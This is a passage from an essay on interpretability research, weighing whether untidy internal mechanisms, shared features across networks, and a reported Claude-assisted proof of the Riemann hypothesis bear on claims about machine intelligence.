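Later work suggests that the arithmetic mechanism is more orderly than it first appeared. The addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, which is closely related to the model in the 2024 study, work for weekdays and months as well as numbers, and Claude 3.5 Haiku also uses an addition feature outside arithmetic problems. Many partial tests can form a general method if together they leave only one answer, as they do in modular addition. Whether someone calls such a mechanism a bag of heuristics or an algorithm may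 depend on how much of it they understand.

An untidy mechanism is no evidence that a system lacks an ability. In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checkable version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof checker verifies each step without any information about how Claude found it, so the theorem would still be proved if Claude's internal mechanism turned out to be a huge collection of special cases.

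The same fact limits what the proof can show about intelligence. The proof shows that a system trained largely on human text can produce something no human had written, but not which internal mechanism was responsible, whether other networks have it, or whether a person would need anything similar to find the same proof. Networks have gained strong abilities well before researchers could explain them, so the mechanisms researchers have been able to compare may not be the ones those abilities depend on.

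### What each premise supports

The evidence supports the claim that researchers can find real causes of particular outputs and that many of a network's smallest parts have a describable role, but it does not support the first premise. To show that the explained mechanisms are typical, researchers would have to choose behaviours at random from a model's ordinary use and count how often their explanations correctly predict the effects of interventions.

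Separately trained networks often learn some of the same features and similar broad categories, and their representations help to predict brain activity. Matching interventions on two systems would show whether they share mechanisms. Such interventions are possible with two networks, as with the flattery direction in Llama and Qwen, but much harder with a network and a human brain.

The third premise holds in a limited form. Some shared structure comes from regularities in the world, since networks can find part of it in satellite images and the positions of atoms. It is unknown how much of the rest comes from human choices.

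The fourth claim, that the shared part of a network is what makes it good at unfamiliar problems, has the least support. Removing universal neurons from GPT-2 makes its predictions worse, which shows that networks use some of what they share, but this is far from enough to establish the claim. A direct test would remove the shared features from a capable model, remove equally active unshared features from a copy, and compare how much worse each performs on tasks that are new to both.
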